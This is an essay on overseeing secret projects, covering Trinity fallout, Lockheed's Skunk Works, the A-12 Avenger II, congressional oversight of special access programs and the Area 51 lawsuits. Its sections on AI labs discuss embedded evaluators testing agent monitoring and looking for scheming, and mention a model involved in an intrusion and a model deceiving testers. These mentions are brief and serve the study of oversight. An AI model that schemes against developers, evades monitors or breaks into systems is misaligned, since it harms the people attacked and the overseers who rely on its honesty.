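Warren reported to Groves on July 21 that no house his teams had checked had received a dangerous amount of dust, but that the dust had been a potentially serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test be held at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. He was blunter the next day in a private letter to Nolan, where he called the test a "narrow escape". He thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady, as the planners had intended.

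### Later estimates of the dose

Researchers have studied the effects ever since. In 1948 a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Warren was now dean of the medical school, surveyed about 1,130 square miles with Atomic Energy Commission funding. They measured beta and gamma radiation and examined 402 small animals. They found no significant immediate danger to people or livestock outside the crater area, but thought it would be rash to rule out harm that might take years to appear.

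Later UCLA surveys also looked for plutonium and found it in soil 88 miles from the explosion. In 1951 the team said it could not yet assess the danger to people living on Chupadera Mesa, a grazing area 28 miles away where the fallout had been heavy. Most of these reports were unclassified, but few people outside the government saw them.

The CDC study, completed in 2010, relied on records instead of new measurements. Its researchers searched the Los Alamos archives and compiled the monitors' readings from 1945. They also found that the monitors' field instruments were not sensitive enough to properly trace the roughly 4.8 kilograms of unfissioned plutonium that the explosion had scattered.

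At Los Alamos, doctors routinely swabbed workers' noses to check whether they had inhaled plutonium. The CDC researchers found no sign that anyone had done this for the ranchers or estimated what they took in from air, water, milk and homegrown vegetables. Without that information, the researchers declined to say how much the test had harmed people.

In 2020, National Cancer Institute researchers tried to fill this gap with a set of papers that estimated radiation doses across New Mexico and projected how many cancers those doses might cause. According to the National Security Archive's summary, five counties accounted for more than 70% of the projected excess cases. The researchers attributed 9.7% of thyroid cancers among the state's 1945 population to the fallout, but only 0.3% of all cancers. They warned that the uncertainties were too large for any firm estimate.

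In 2023 another group modeled where the fallout had come down. By the Archive's account, they found more radioactive material in 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties than in some counties elsewhere whose residents already qualified for federal compensation. This strengthens the case for compensating New Mexicans too, but it doesn't show how many became ill, because the amount that lands in a county is only loosely related to what its residents breathe or eat. Later modeling cannot replace the nose swabs and water tests that could have measured this exposure in July 1945.

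### What liability achieved

The doctors nevertheless accomplished a good deal. They put monitors on the roads and had soldiers ready to evacuate people. Estimates of the dose are still based on the monitors' readings. Groves also accepted Warren's advice that the site was too small for another such test. The doctors did all this in a few weeks, under a commander who had at first treated the subject as propaganda.

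Groves seems to have agreed mainly because he feared lawsuits. When he visited Los Alamos in April 1945 to hear about the test, his first questions were about legal matters. He thought good records would protect the Army from damage claims. At the request of the project's claims officer, Hempelmann told the monitors to keep signed, handwritten notes for use in court, and he told Hoffman to expect to be the chief witness. Concern for the ranchers' health might have justified the same precautions, but there is little sign that it alone would have persuaded Groves.

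Fear of liability is useful because it gives an organization a reason to avoid injuring people and to collect evidence in its own defense. But once someone may have been injured and needs to know, the same fear gives the organization a reason to say nothing. It is impossible to prove that this is why nobody warned the Ratliffs, but the explanation fits Hempelmann's remark about getting away with it.

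More authority might not have changed the outcome. The doctors agreed to the 75 R limit and left the Ratliffs where they were. Hoffman had the power to evacuate Bingham and chose not to. With a veto over the test, the doctors might have waited two or three days for steadier weather, which by Warren's account could have been much worse. They also lacked knowledge, and the deadline left them little time to acquire it.

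Still, an adviser's success depended heavily on how much the commander stood to lose by listening. In 1946, with the war over and no president waiting for the results, Warren ran radiation safety for the Navy's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. The second test contaminated ships so badly that the Navy gave up cleaning several of them, yet officers often sent their men into unsafe areas. But Warren urged an early end to the operation and helped get the third test cancelled, according to the Nuclear Museum.

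### A safety team that can stop the work

A closed lab's safety team would probably start out like Hempelmann's group, with good access to the work and superiors who want it to succeed. To have more than advisory power, the team would need to act before the dangerous step, which for an AI company might be a large training run or a decision to give a new model access to the internet or to the code that trains its successor. The simplest arrangement is to require the safety team's written consent, so that the work waits if the team is unsure. At Trinity, the test went ahead unless somebody objected, and the safety staff had no authority until the dust was already in the air.

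The team would also need to set its limits well before the deadline. The doctors chose their final figures for Trinity two days before the test, when a strict limit could have upset a schedule tied to the Potsdam conference. A lab could write down which test results would halt a project, and bar the executives responsible for the schedule from changing those criteria. Hubbard's experience suggests that the chief executive should also need the board's consent to dismiss the head of safety or look for a more agreeable one. Boards can give in to the same pressures, and a company can repeal its own rules, so these rules would be more durable in a contract with an outsider or in law.

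None of this would tell people outside the lab that something had gone wrong. Groves feared lawsuits because the ranchers could see the flash and the burns on their cattle. If a closed lab's model broke into someone's computer systems, the victim might notice nothing, and the lab would have the same reason to keep quiet that the Army had. Liability would be a stronger check on such a lab if its safety team had to report serious incidents to an outside body that could inform the people affected.

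## Embedded overseers: Lockheed's Skunk Works and outside evaluators at AI companies

An embedded overseer belongs to an outside organization but works inside a secret program and sees what happens there as it happens. American military and intelligence agencies have long supervised secret aircraft projects this way. In 2026, AI companies began letting in outside evaluators on terms that look similar, except that the evaluators, unlike the agencies, are not customers.

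### Kelly Johnson's rules

Lockheed set up its secret aircraft shop in Burbank, California, in 1943 to build a jet fighter quickly. It became known as the Skunk Works, and Clarence "Kelly" Johnson ran it until 1975. He wrote 14 rules for managing such projects. Many protect the manager, who should have almost complete control and report to a division president or higher, but several concern the customer.

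Rule 2 requires small but strong project offices on both sides, so that a few people who can make decisions deal directly with each other. Rule 3 restricts the number of people connected with the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the usual staff. Rule 5 keeps required reports to a minimum, but the contractor must record important work thoroughly.

The main financial check is Rule 6, which requires a monthly review of the money spent or committed and the projected cost of finishing the job. Johnson added that the books should not be 90 days late and that overruns should never surprise the customer.

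Other rules reduce what the customer checks for itself. Rule 8 leaves more of the basic inspection to subcontractors and suppliers, to avoid duplicate inspections. Rule 9 has the contractor do the early flight tests, because Johnson thought a company that didn't test its own aircraft would soon forget how to design them. In return, Rule 10 requires the two sides to agree on specifications well before signing a contract. Johnson recommended listing the important military specifications that the contractor did not intend to meet, with the reasons, which let the customer object in advance.

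Rule 12 calls for mutual trust and daily cooperation between the two project offices, and Rule 13 strictly controls access by everyone else. Together, the rules give a few outsiders a close view of the work and keep almost all of it from the rest. Daily contact makes problems harder to hide, but it can also turn an overseer into a colleague who wants the project to succeed.

The system depended heavily on Johnson's candor. In the 1950s he was developing a hydrogen-fueled spy plane for the Air Force when he concluded that it would never have enough range. He advised the Air Force to cancel it, and the program ended. A manager who needed the work more might have delayed reporting the problem.

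### Building the U-2

The U-2, a spy plane that Lockheed built for the CIA, shows how these practices worked. The fullest account is *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (1992), a formerly secret CIA history by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 project in November 1954, and Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director, ran it. Bissell's plan for the whole operation, including a test site and three overseas bases, had 357 positions, and CIA employees would fill only 92 of them.

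Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 aircraft, a trainer and spare parts, with the Air Force supplying the engines. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, said he could spend only $22 million because the agency also had to buy cameras and survival equipment. They settled on a fixed price, with a review three-quarters of the way through in case costs were going to exceed it. The final contract, signed in March 1955, set the price at $22.5 million. Work had started well before then, and Bissell had mailed a check for more than $1.2 million to Johnson's home to keep it going.

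The CIA gave Lockheed performance specifications, which set out what the plane had to do. The Air Force's usual technical specifications would have covered how to build it in much more detail. Johnson's engineers worked close to the assembly line. When mechanics ran into trouble, the engineers gathered them around the drafting tables, and they often fixed the design within hours by penciling changes onto the drawings.

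Johnson had promised a first flight by the beginning of August 1955, and the plane flew that week. Lockheed delivered the aircraft on time, and the CIA never needed the cost review. In 1958 the two sides agreed on a final price of just under $19 million, about 16% below the contract amount. Good management helped, but Lockheed also saved money by reusing tooling from its F-104 fighter for much of the airframe.

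Bissell's office had an unusually easy time judging the results, because the CIA's own pilots would fly the spy plane and could see whether it reached 70,000 feet. The agency could check performance, cost and delivery without inspecting every detail of the plane's construction.

### What the customer had little reason to check

The CIA also cared about safety when an accident would endanger the mission. The first U-2 engines tended to flame out at high altitude, and the pilot had to descend to restart them. Over the Soviet Union, descending would have brought the plane within reach of fighters. The CIA installed a better engine before the first Soviet overflights in July 1956.

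The customer had less reason to look for harm to people outside the mission. Lockheed's Burbank factories, where the Skunk Works was based, used large amounts of industrial solvent, some of which got into the groundwater. In 1996 Lockheed Martin agreed to pay about $60 million to some 1,300 residents who blamed the plant for illnesses and other damage. The complex also made ordinary aircraft, so it would be unfair to blame all the pollution on secret work. But a customer who checked only altitude, price and delivery dates wouldn't have found the contamination.

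Secrecy played a more direct part in a dispute about workers' health. In the late 1980s, employees who had built stealth aircraft at Burbank complained of illnesses they attributed to the materials, and some said that security rules had kept them from telling their doctors what they had handled. In 1989 the federal workplace safety agency proposed fines of about $1.5 million against Lockheed, mainly over its injury records and its failure to train workers about hazardous chemicals. The case showed that an agency with a different job could find problems at a plant with many military customers on site, although the fines did not establish what had made anyone ill.

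The public also got misleading explanations. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the U-2's test flights led to a surge in UFO reports, because nobody expected an aircraft to fly that high. Air Force investigators could match many sightings to the flight logs, but they couldn't tell the people who had reported them. This probably did little harm, but the public had to rely on officials who had promised to keep the customer's secret.

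Similarly, an investor in a closed lab has good reason to check whether the research is working and what it will cost, but much less reason to look for dangers to other people.

### The A-12 Avenger II

A customer's representatives don't always use what they know, even about cost. Ben Rich, Johnson's successor, said Johnson had an unwritten fifteenth rule against doing business with the Navy. One of the Navy's secret projects, which Lockheed did not build, later became the best-known failure of this kind of oversight.

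The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, unrelated to the Lockheed spy plane also called the A-12. The Navy ran it as a special access program, often called a black program, which limits access more tightly than ordinary classification. In January 1988, the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the plane under a contract capped at about $4.8 billion. The companies were supposed to absorb any costs above that.

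They sent the Navy regular cost reports, much as Rule 6 recommends. David Christensen, a scholar of defense contracting, later published the figures for April 1990. By then the companies should have finished work budgeted at $2,080 million. They had finished work budgeted at only $1,491 million, and it had cost them $1,950 million. Cost analysts compare the last two numbers to measure efficiency:

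cost efficiency = budgeted cost of finished work ÷ actual cost = 1,491 ÷ 1,950 ≈ 0.76

Each dollar was therefore buying about 76 cents' worth of planned work. The budget for the whole job was $4,046 million. If efficiency stayed the same, the final cost would be:

4,046 × (1,950 ÷ 1,491) ≈ $5,290 million

This was about $450 million over the ceiling, but the companies were still forecasting $4,400 million. To meet that forecast, they would have had to do the remaining $2,555 million of work for $2,450 million, after overspending on almost everything so far. Pentagon analysts knew from hundreds of earlier contracts that such recoveries almost never happened once a project was well under way.

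Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was reviewing the Pentagon's major aircraft programs that spring. In late April he told Congress that he would keep the A-12 but buy fewer of them. Around the start of June, the companies told the Navy that the plane would be late and that its cost would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

The Secretary of the Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beach reported in November 1990 that the cost data had clearly shown serious trouble and that financial analysts had pointed it out, but managers on both sides had preferred more hopeful forecasts. He blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that he did not think was unique to the Navy. Program managers were under pressure to keep their programs alive, and bad news could endanger both a program and a career. The Navy disciplined the program manager and two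 admirals.

The Navy's project office had the access that Johnson's rules recommend, and it received the right numbers. But the same people had to both judge and defend the program. Secrecy made this worse by limiting how many others could question the figures. An analyst whose manager rejected a forecast had few cleared people to take it to. Members of Congress had a separate route to information about black programs, but they heard Cheney's optimistic account.

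Cheney cancelled the A-12 on January 7, 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him what it would cost or when it would be ready. The government had paid about $2.7 billion and had no finished plane. The lawsuit over who owed whom lasted until 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to provide about $400 million in aircraft and credits. The power to withhold payment ended the program, but only after the truth about the program had reached an official willing to use that power.

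### The first embedded evaluators at AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators of AI mostly tested finished models over a remote connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this timing is wrong for some of the worst risks, which can arise during internal deployment and often depend on how the company monitors and restricts the model. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, and at a closed lab they might never happen.

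*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that a company gives its own staff who do similar work. It describes two early attempts. In one, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

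That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask staff how the data had been put together, and they requested a fuller set of records when the first was inadequate. But they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

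In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outsiders could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI also published principles for assessors. One of the seven listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

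Anthropic's program is harder to assess. Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, but the March pilot involved one person for three weeks. METR has continued to study the company, and in November it reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it differs from having evaluators permanently inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI's terms can be examined the most closely.

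### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment required. These could include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

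Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It is investigating whether training rewards scheming, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal deployment, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

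METR planned one assessment to look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and another to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help OpenAI find and correct problems during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he welcomes the help and considers all four groups good choices.

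The nonprofit lab Transluce has a six-week assignment from early December, the shortest of those with a published length. It is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes they write before answering. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and office space.

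Three terms determine how much the public will learn.

OpenAI sees the reports first and can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion. It cannot have Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Both groups can tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

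**Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule is a reasonable way to keep unverified claims out of a safety report, but the less Apollo can see for itself, the more it depends on OpenAI to confirm what employees say.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. This still leaves it plenty to write about OpenAI, but the same clause would prevent it from publishing any results about the models of a company that had released none.

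### The dispute over access

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the internal Slack messages in which employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

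Requiring that the company know about a conversation beforehand may matter more than it seems. An employee might mention a worry to a visitor over coffee, but be much less willing to do so under that condition. Under Johnson's rules, the two project offices talked every day, although he was just as strict about keeping everyone else out.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz thinks the program may well meet what OpenAI agreed to under a White House accord on AI, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's stronger promise.

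The disagreement grew sharper in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and accused Meinke of trying to influence ongoing talks, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to examine.

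Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, and outsiders can't tell which side is describing the negotiations more fairly. But if Meinke is right about the current offer, Apollo could not answer most of its four questions. Evidence from part of one model's training reveals little about whether other models have misbehaved during internal deployment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

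The public knows about this dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, a right the analysts on the A-12 did not have. OpenAI could still refuse Apollo's requests, but Apollo could disclose the refusal publicly.

### Customers and guests

The five questions bring out the differences between a military customer and an invited evaluator.

| Question | Customer's project office | OpenAI's embedded evaluators |
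|---|---|---|
| Who was told? | A small group of cleared officials | Staff from four outside organizations |
| What could they see? | Daily work, costs and test results | Selected models, records and staff, with the scope in dispute |
| Could they judge it? | Yes for cost and performance, less so for wider harm | They have the skills, but perhaps not enough evidence |
| What could they stop? | Payments, and with them the program | Nothing directly; they can report or leave |
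| Whom could they tell? | Their cleared superiors | OpenAI's executives, its board committee and, with redactions, the public |

The customer's great advantage over an outside evaluator is money. Houston could tell Lockheed that $22 million was all he had, and Lockheed had no other buyer for a secret spy plane. If Apollo Research withdraws, OpenAI may be embarrassed, but it keeps its models, staff and income. Apollo would lose its access, so it has a reason to accept less than it wanted. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo itself warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

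The evaluators have two advantages over the Navy's project office. They look for dangers to other people, which a customer may ignore, and their careers don't depend on the success of the model they examine. An evaluator that also controlled funding, as a customer does, would be a stronger overseer than either.

### What SSI would have to grant

SSI could invite evaluators at any time, but its small size would make the arrangement awkward. A team of six, the size of Apollo's, would add about one outsider for every eight employees, and it would be hard to keep them away from unrelated work. The evaluators could get to know everyone, though, and a warning would not have to pass through many layers of management.

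The main objection would be that evaluators might carry ideas to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. They point out that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. SSI already trusts about fifty employees with its secrets, so it would be hard to argue that it cannot trust two or three carefully chosen evaluators.

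Like any second team checking an AI system, those evaluators would need access to the models, test records and computing power throughout training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should also be able to talk to any employee without telling management first. SSI could protect a new learning method by limiting what evaluators write down, but it would have to let them examine what the resulting system does.

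SSI would need a different publication rule from the one Transluce accepted. Its evaluators would have to be free to publish conclusions about unreleased models, even if they left out the technical evidence. They could report, for example, that the company's most capable system had tried to deceive its testers, or that monitoring covered only half of its internal use, without revealing how the system was trained. Charnock and colleagues call for detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before findings are published. At a closed lab, such a clause would defeat the purpose of outside evaluation, because there might be no other source of information.

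Finally, someone with power over the company would have to receive the evaluators' findings directly, including those that managers dispute. OpenAI has a board committee for this, but SSI is not publicly known to have an equivalent. Its investors could exert some of that power by releasing money or chips in stages and requiring an evaluator's report before each stage, much as the CIA reserved the right to review Lockheed's costs three-quarters of the way through. The investors would have to agree to this before paying, and to let the evaluators warn someone else if the investors ignored the findings.

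## Oversight by cleared legislators, auditors and courts

The CIA and the Navy could discipline their contractors because they controlled the money, but they got that money from Congress. Legislators can therefore end a secret program by cutting its funding, and auditors and judges can sometimes examine one without depending on it for their careers. But all of them must first know that the program exists, and the department that runs it usually controls what they learn.

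### Congress and the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste in military spending. In 1943 his investigators began asking about an enormous plant near Pasco, Washington. This was Hanford, where the Manhattan Project would make plutonium. On June 17, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a secret development that only two or three men in the world knew about, which was a considerable exaggeration. Truman replied "that's all I want to hear" and dropped the inquiry.

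Truman soon learned more anyway, and in July he wrote to a former Senate colleague that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make "a terrific explosion". The Army had lost some of its secrecy without receiving any scrutiny. When Truman asked about Hanford again in March 1944, Stimson refused him and called him "a nuisance" in his diary. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

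The Army hid much of the project's spending in broad budget lines with names like "Expediting Production". By early 1944 the sums were too large to escape questions in Congress. On February 18, Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush explained the project to House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders. They briefed a few senators in June. The leaders agreed to get the money through Congress without a public explanation. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $2 billion.

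These legislators had power because Stimson needed their help. But they had no scientists of their own, and nearly everything they knew came from the people asking them for money. Early in 1945, Representative Albert Engel threatened to bring up the project's spending on the House floor. In May the Army took him and four colleagues to see Oak Ridge, and they came away satisfied. They could see on the tour that the Army had built something very large, but they could hardly learn whether the bomb would work or where its fallout would land.

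In 1946 Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with its own staff, and required the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Few congressional committees have had so much power over an agency. Critics complained that the committee promoted nuclear energy as eagerly as the commission did, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

### What the Pentagon must report

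Congress accepted less oversight of the military's special access programs. The main law, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 1987 and requires the secretary of defense to inform the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, including the two defense appropriations subcommittees.

| What the committees must learn | When | Still mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| That a new program is about to start | At least 30 days before | Yes |
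| Which programs are new, and why they need special secrecy | By February 1 each year | Apparently not since 2021 |
| The cost and progress of every program | By March 1 each year | Apparently not since 2021 |
| Plans to declassify a program or change its classification | Normally 14 days before | Yes |
| Changes to the criteria for special access | Promptly | Yes |

The March report covers each program's milestones, past costs and expected costs for the next several years. The February report has to list existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which helps the committees notice when they are paying for the same thing twice. Neither report has to cover dangers to people outside the program.

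These two reports have lapsed, but this is hard to discover because Section 119 still contains both duties, in the version that the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* gave in August 2026. A note to a different section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* ends the requirement for dozens of Pentagon reports, including these two, after December 31, 2021. Congress exempted a handful of others, but no amendment through December 2024 exempted these two.

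The Pentagon may still send the reports voluntarily, and it must still request funding every year. On December 27, 2021, four days before the deadline, Congress also added another provision to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which forbids the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs. That protects the committees' right to examine programs, but they also rely on an annual report to learn which ones to examine. Oddly, the Pentagon must still send them a yearly report on programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a less restrictive kind of secrecy.

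### Waived programs

The secretary can withhold information from reports to the committees if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information and the reason for withholding it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, who make up at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress. They are legally entitled to whatever the secretary left out of a report, so it is unclear how much they are entitled to now that the requirements for the two main reports have expired.

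The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) also allows the committees' staff directors and one security manager access to these waived programs. It extends the same arrangement to the intelligence committees for programs in their jurisdiction. Anyone else needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense.

Access to other special access programs is wider. Every member of the relevant committees may see them, but only one professional staff member from each party may have access to all of a committee's programs. Members' personal staff may not see any. A legislator from another committee can apply for access, and if a committee's leaders object, the secretary or deputy secretary decides.

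These rules also restrict who may talk to Congress. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), contractors may not give legislators program material without approval from the Pentagon office that manages special access. Whistleblower law provides some exceptions, but the committees usually learn about a secret aircraft from the officials buying it and seldom hear from the contractor's engineers.

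### Internal reviewers, inspectors and auditors

The Pentagon reviews the programs itself through a Special Access Program Oversight Committee. The deputy secretary of defense chairs it, and its 20 or so members are all senior Pentagon officials. Each year they consider whether every program still needs special secrecy. Some members, like the department's head of cost assessment, have reason to be skeptical of a program's managers. But the committee's job is to make sure that the programs meet military needs and protect their information, which doesn't clearly include considering dangers to the public, such as a risk to a nearby town.

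The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent and must report to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. The secretary can block an inspector general's audit on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. In 1992 the inspector general examined Timber Wind, a secret project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, and concluded that the Pentagon had not adequately justified the project's special access status.

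That audit began after an outsider, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, obtained documents about Timber Wind and complained to the inspector general. One of the documents put the chance that the rocket would crash in New Zealand during a proposed test flight at 1 in 2,325. By the time the audit came out, the Pentagon had moved the project out of special access. The inspector general could see the whole file but had not raised concerns about the project before Aftergood, who could see only part of it, complained.

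The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has less assured access. The Pentagon admits GAO staff to special access programs one project at a time. It first consults the leaders of the defense committees, unless a law has already assigned GAO the work. Congress has evidently doubted the Pentagon's cooperation with GAO more generally, because it ordered the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025), which examined how the department answers or denies GAO's requests.

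An agency's rules can also omit an overseer's authority. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises classification across the government and has the power to review special access programs, but the Air Force's new policy on those programs in 2017 did not acknowledge that power. The office's director, Mark Bradley, called this an error, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017).

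### Whether a few informed legislators are enough

Defenders of this system say that a few well-placed members are enough, because a program that loses its money ends. They can point to the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed nuclear weapon for destroying buried bunkers. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded nuclear weapons work, opposed the weapon even though a Republican president wanted it. Congress refused the $27.6 million requested for 2005, and the administration gave up the project that October.

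This is good evidence that one determined chairman can stop a weapon, but weaker evidence that secret oversight works. The weapon's design was classified, but the project's existence was public, so Hobson could argue against it openly and read what independent physicists had written about its fallout. A chairman overseeing a waived program can't do either.

Critics cite a July 17, 2003, briefing on a National Security Agency program that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received the briefing and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter that day. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He locked away a copy and released it in December 2005, after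 *The New York Times* had exposed the program.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that a senator has many ways to influence the executive branch and "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. Rockefeller could indeed have pressed for more briefings or tried to hold up the agency's money. But he would have had to start that fight without knowing whether he was right, and he couldn't have told most of his colleagues what it was about.

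A dispute over a stealth satellite the following year showed that a committee could judge a secret program and still be unable to stop it. Rockefeller's whole committee knew about the satellite, and its staff could study it. According to press reports, the committee had voted twice to end the program, whose estimated cost had risen from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The appropriations committees kept funding it. In December 2004, Rockefeller told the Senate that an unnamed program was wasteful and dangerous to national security, but he could not explain why. The director of national intelligence reportedly cancelled the satellite in 2007.

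The critics are right about waived programs. Members without staff cannot judge a complicated technology, and they may get an overly optimistic account of it, as Congress did with the A-12 Avenger II. Better access would fix that, but the informed members might still not get their way. Cutting funding is also a clumsy response when a member's only complaint is a missing safety measure.

### The Area 51 lawsuits

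People who believe a secret program has harmed them can sue without a security clearance. The best-known attempt concerned the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, where the CIA had first tested the U-2. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998), Wally Kasza, a sheet metal worker there, and several colleagues sought help from an environmental law center at George Washington University. They said the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and they blamed the fumes for breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes.

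In 1994, former workers and two workers' widows, Stella Kasza and Helen Frost, brought two suits under the federal hazardous waste law. Frost's suit accused the Air Force of mishandling waste, and Kasza's accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the base, which the law requires it to do every year. The plaintiffs wanted inspections, an inventory of the waste, public disclosure and an end to the burning, but did not ask for compensation, according to the appeals court's ruling in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

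The Air Force withheld almost all of the evidence. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. She listed ten categories of secrets, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that an enemy could uncover a secret by combining facts that look harmless individually. A list of waste chemicals, for instance, might help a foreign engineer guess what the base was testing.

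The Supreme Court set the rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the plaintiff cannot have the evidence, however badly they need it.

*Reynolds* itself shows the danger of trusting such claims. The widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash wanted the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to release it without reading the report. The government eventually declassified it. The scholar Louis Fisher found that it revealed serious negligence and contained no state secrets, according to a paper from the American Constitution Society. In the Area 51 case, the judges did read the government's classified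 explanations in private, but the workers' lawyers could not see them, so nobody who disagreed with the Air Force could point out mistakes.

Frost's suit failed completely. The trial judge ruled that without the secret evidence she could not even prove that the base had any hazardous waste. In January 1998 the appeals court agreed that the case could not continue, because its subject was a state secret.

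Kasza's suit was also dismissed, but it accomplished more. After she filed it, the EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste. Nevada officials with the right clearances received the inspection report, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance. The trial judge found that the lawsuit had brought about the inspection and the inventory.

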